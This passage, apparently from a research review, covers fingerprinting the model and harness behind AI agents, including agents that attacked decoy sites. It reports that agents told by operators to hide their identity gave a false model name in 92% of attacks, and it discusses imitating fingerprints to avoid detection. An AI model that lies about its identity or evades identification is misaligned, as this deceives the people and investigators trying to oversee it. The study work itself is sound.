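These agents named their model correctly far more often than the models that Yan and colleagues questioned did, perhaps because an agent's settings often contain the name of its model. But in about a third of attacks the agents gave at least one false name, usually that of a model no longer in service, so Pasquini and colleagues disregard any name on a list of common false ones.

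A separate decoy identified the harness by how it handled ordinary steps, such as hiding passwords from the model or stopping a slow command. It was right in 92% of attacks across four harnesses. One of them, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test cannot fully separate Claude Code's behavior from the model's.

The table brings together the results for the four methods. The models and tasks differed, so the figures do not rank them.

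| Evidence | Models tested | Accuracy on listed models | Unlisted models | Unfamiliar harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 25 | 99.0% with ten answers | 90% recognised as unknown | 94.1% with ten answers from seven models |
| Browser sessions | 14 | 73% to 79% (F1) | Often little better than chance | About chance |
| Programming jobs | 24 | 91% to 99% | 85% to 88% recognised as unknown | Not tested |
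| Stated names and writing style | 15 | 90% to 92% | Can be named only if the agent states its model | 90% to 92% |

In all these tests, the researchers chose the model and so knew the right answer. There is much less evidence from agents in real use. Pasquini and colleagues put a few decoys on the internet and recorded real attempted attacks. In one, they identified the model as DeepSeek V4.1 and the harness as DeepSeek Harness, neither of which they had tested. The style classifier can return only models on its list, so the model's name presumably came from the agent itself, and Pasquini and colleagues report no outside confirmation. They also cite a campaign investigated by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Those files identified the model and harness directly, so no fingerprint was needed.

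### Why the types do not pool

Kreps and Wilson's weak incumbent fights to deter later entrants, but an agent has no comparable reason to choose an elephant over a giraffe or to reread a file it has just edited. As far as the agent can tell, nobody will treat it differently as a result, so imitating another model's habits would not be worth even a little effort. The agent may also be unaware that anyone is identifying it. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that a website that only records actions gives the visitor no direct sign that it is being identified.

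These conditions may not last. A website operator who knows which model is visiting can choose manipulations that work on that model, so the agent's owner has a reason to hide which model it uses. A provider that sells a cheap model under the name of an expensive one has a reason to make the two look alike. Fingerprints can be imitated, so a match becomes weaker evidence once someone gains from a false one.

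Models can also come to resemble each other without any intent to deceive, because developers often train new models on the output of existing ones (*distillation*). In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe how this spreads the same reasoning steps and mistakes from a few dominant models to many others. To measure the resemblance, they separate optional habits from the actions a task requires, which any two successful agents will share. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten coding agents were identifiable by their habits, but that similar or distilled models behaved more alike.

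### Identity and disposition

A prober that has identified an agent's model with near certainty still does not know what instructions the model has received, and two agents that share a model may have opposite aims. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, therefore treat two questions separately when investigating scams. The first is which model runs a chatbot, since the answer could lead investigators to the company that supplies the model. The second is whether two chatbots have the same *system prompt*, the hidden instructions an operator gives the model.

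An agent's writing style can reveal its underlying model even when the agent lies about its identity. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to conceal their identity and give a particular false name, and the agents did so in 92% of attacks. Their writing style still identified the right model in 77% of attacks, compared with 81% without the instruction.

To predict whether an agent will give a false name, the prober has to average over the instructions it might have:

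P(false name | model) = Σ P(instruction) × P(false name | model, instruction).

Without the instruction to lie, the stated name was right in 95% of attacks, so at most 5% produced a false name. If the prober thinks that a quarter of operators give such an instruction, it should estimate the chance of a false name at no more than 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 27%. If it thinks that nearly all of them do, the estimate is close to 92%. Greater certainty about the model does not narrow this range. A false name given on instruction is evidence about the operator's intentions more than the model's.

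The harness also affects how a model works. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three harnesses on the same 50 tasks. Changing the harness changed the amount of text a model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the share of tasks it solved by at most 8 percentage points. A prober that knew only the model could have predicted its success rate fairly well but not its running costs.

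Many of the habits that identify a model are also unrelated to anything else the prober wants to know. A preference for giraffes, for example, gives no reason to expect honesty. Lugoloobi and colleagues found no significant correlation between how easy a model was to recognise and how many questions it answered correctly. LIDAR's measurements are more relevant to a prospective user because they include whether an agent checks its work and whether it follows its instructions when a test contradicts them. But they come from three small jobs with a known harness, and LIDAR uses them only to find the closest match.

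Identifying the model behind an agent is useful mainly because the prober can then draw on what others have already learned about that model. If the model behaves similarly across instructions, harnesses and partners, a prober can identify it with ten questions and then rely on thousands of earlier observations. If its behaviour varies, as GPT-5.2's honesty did from one game to another, the prober needs observations from a setting like the one it faces.
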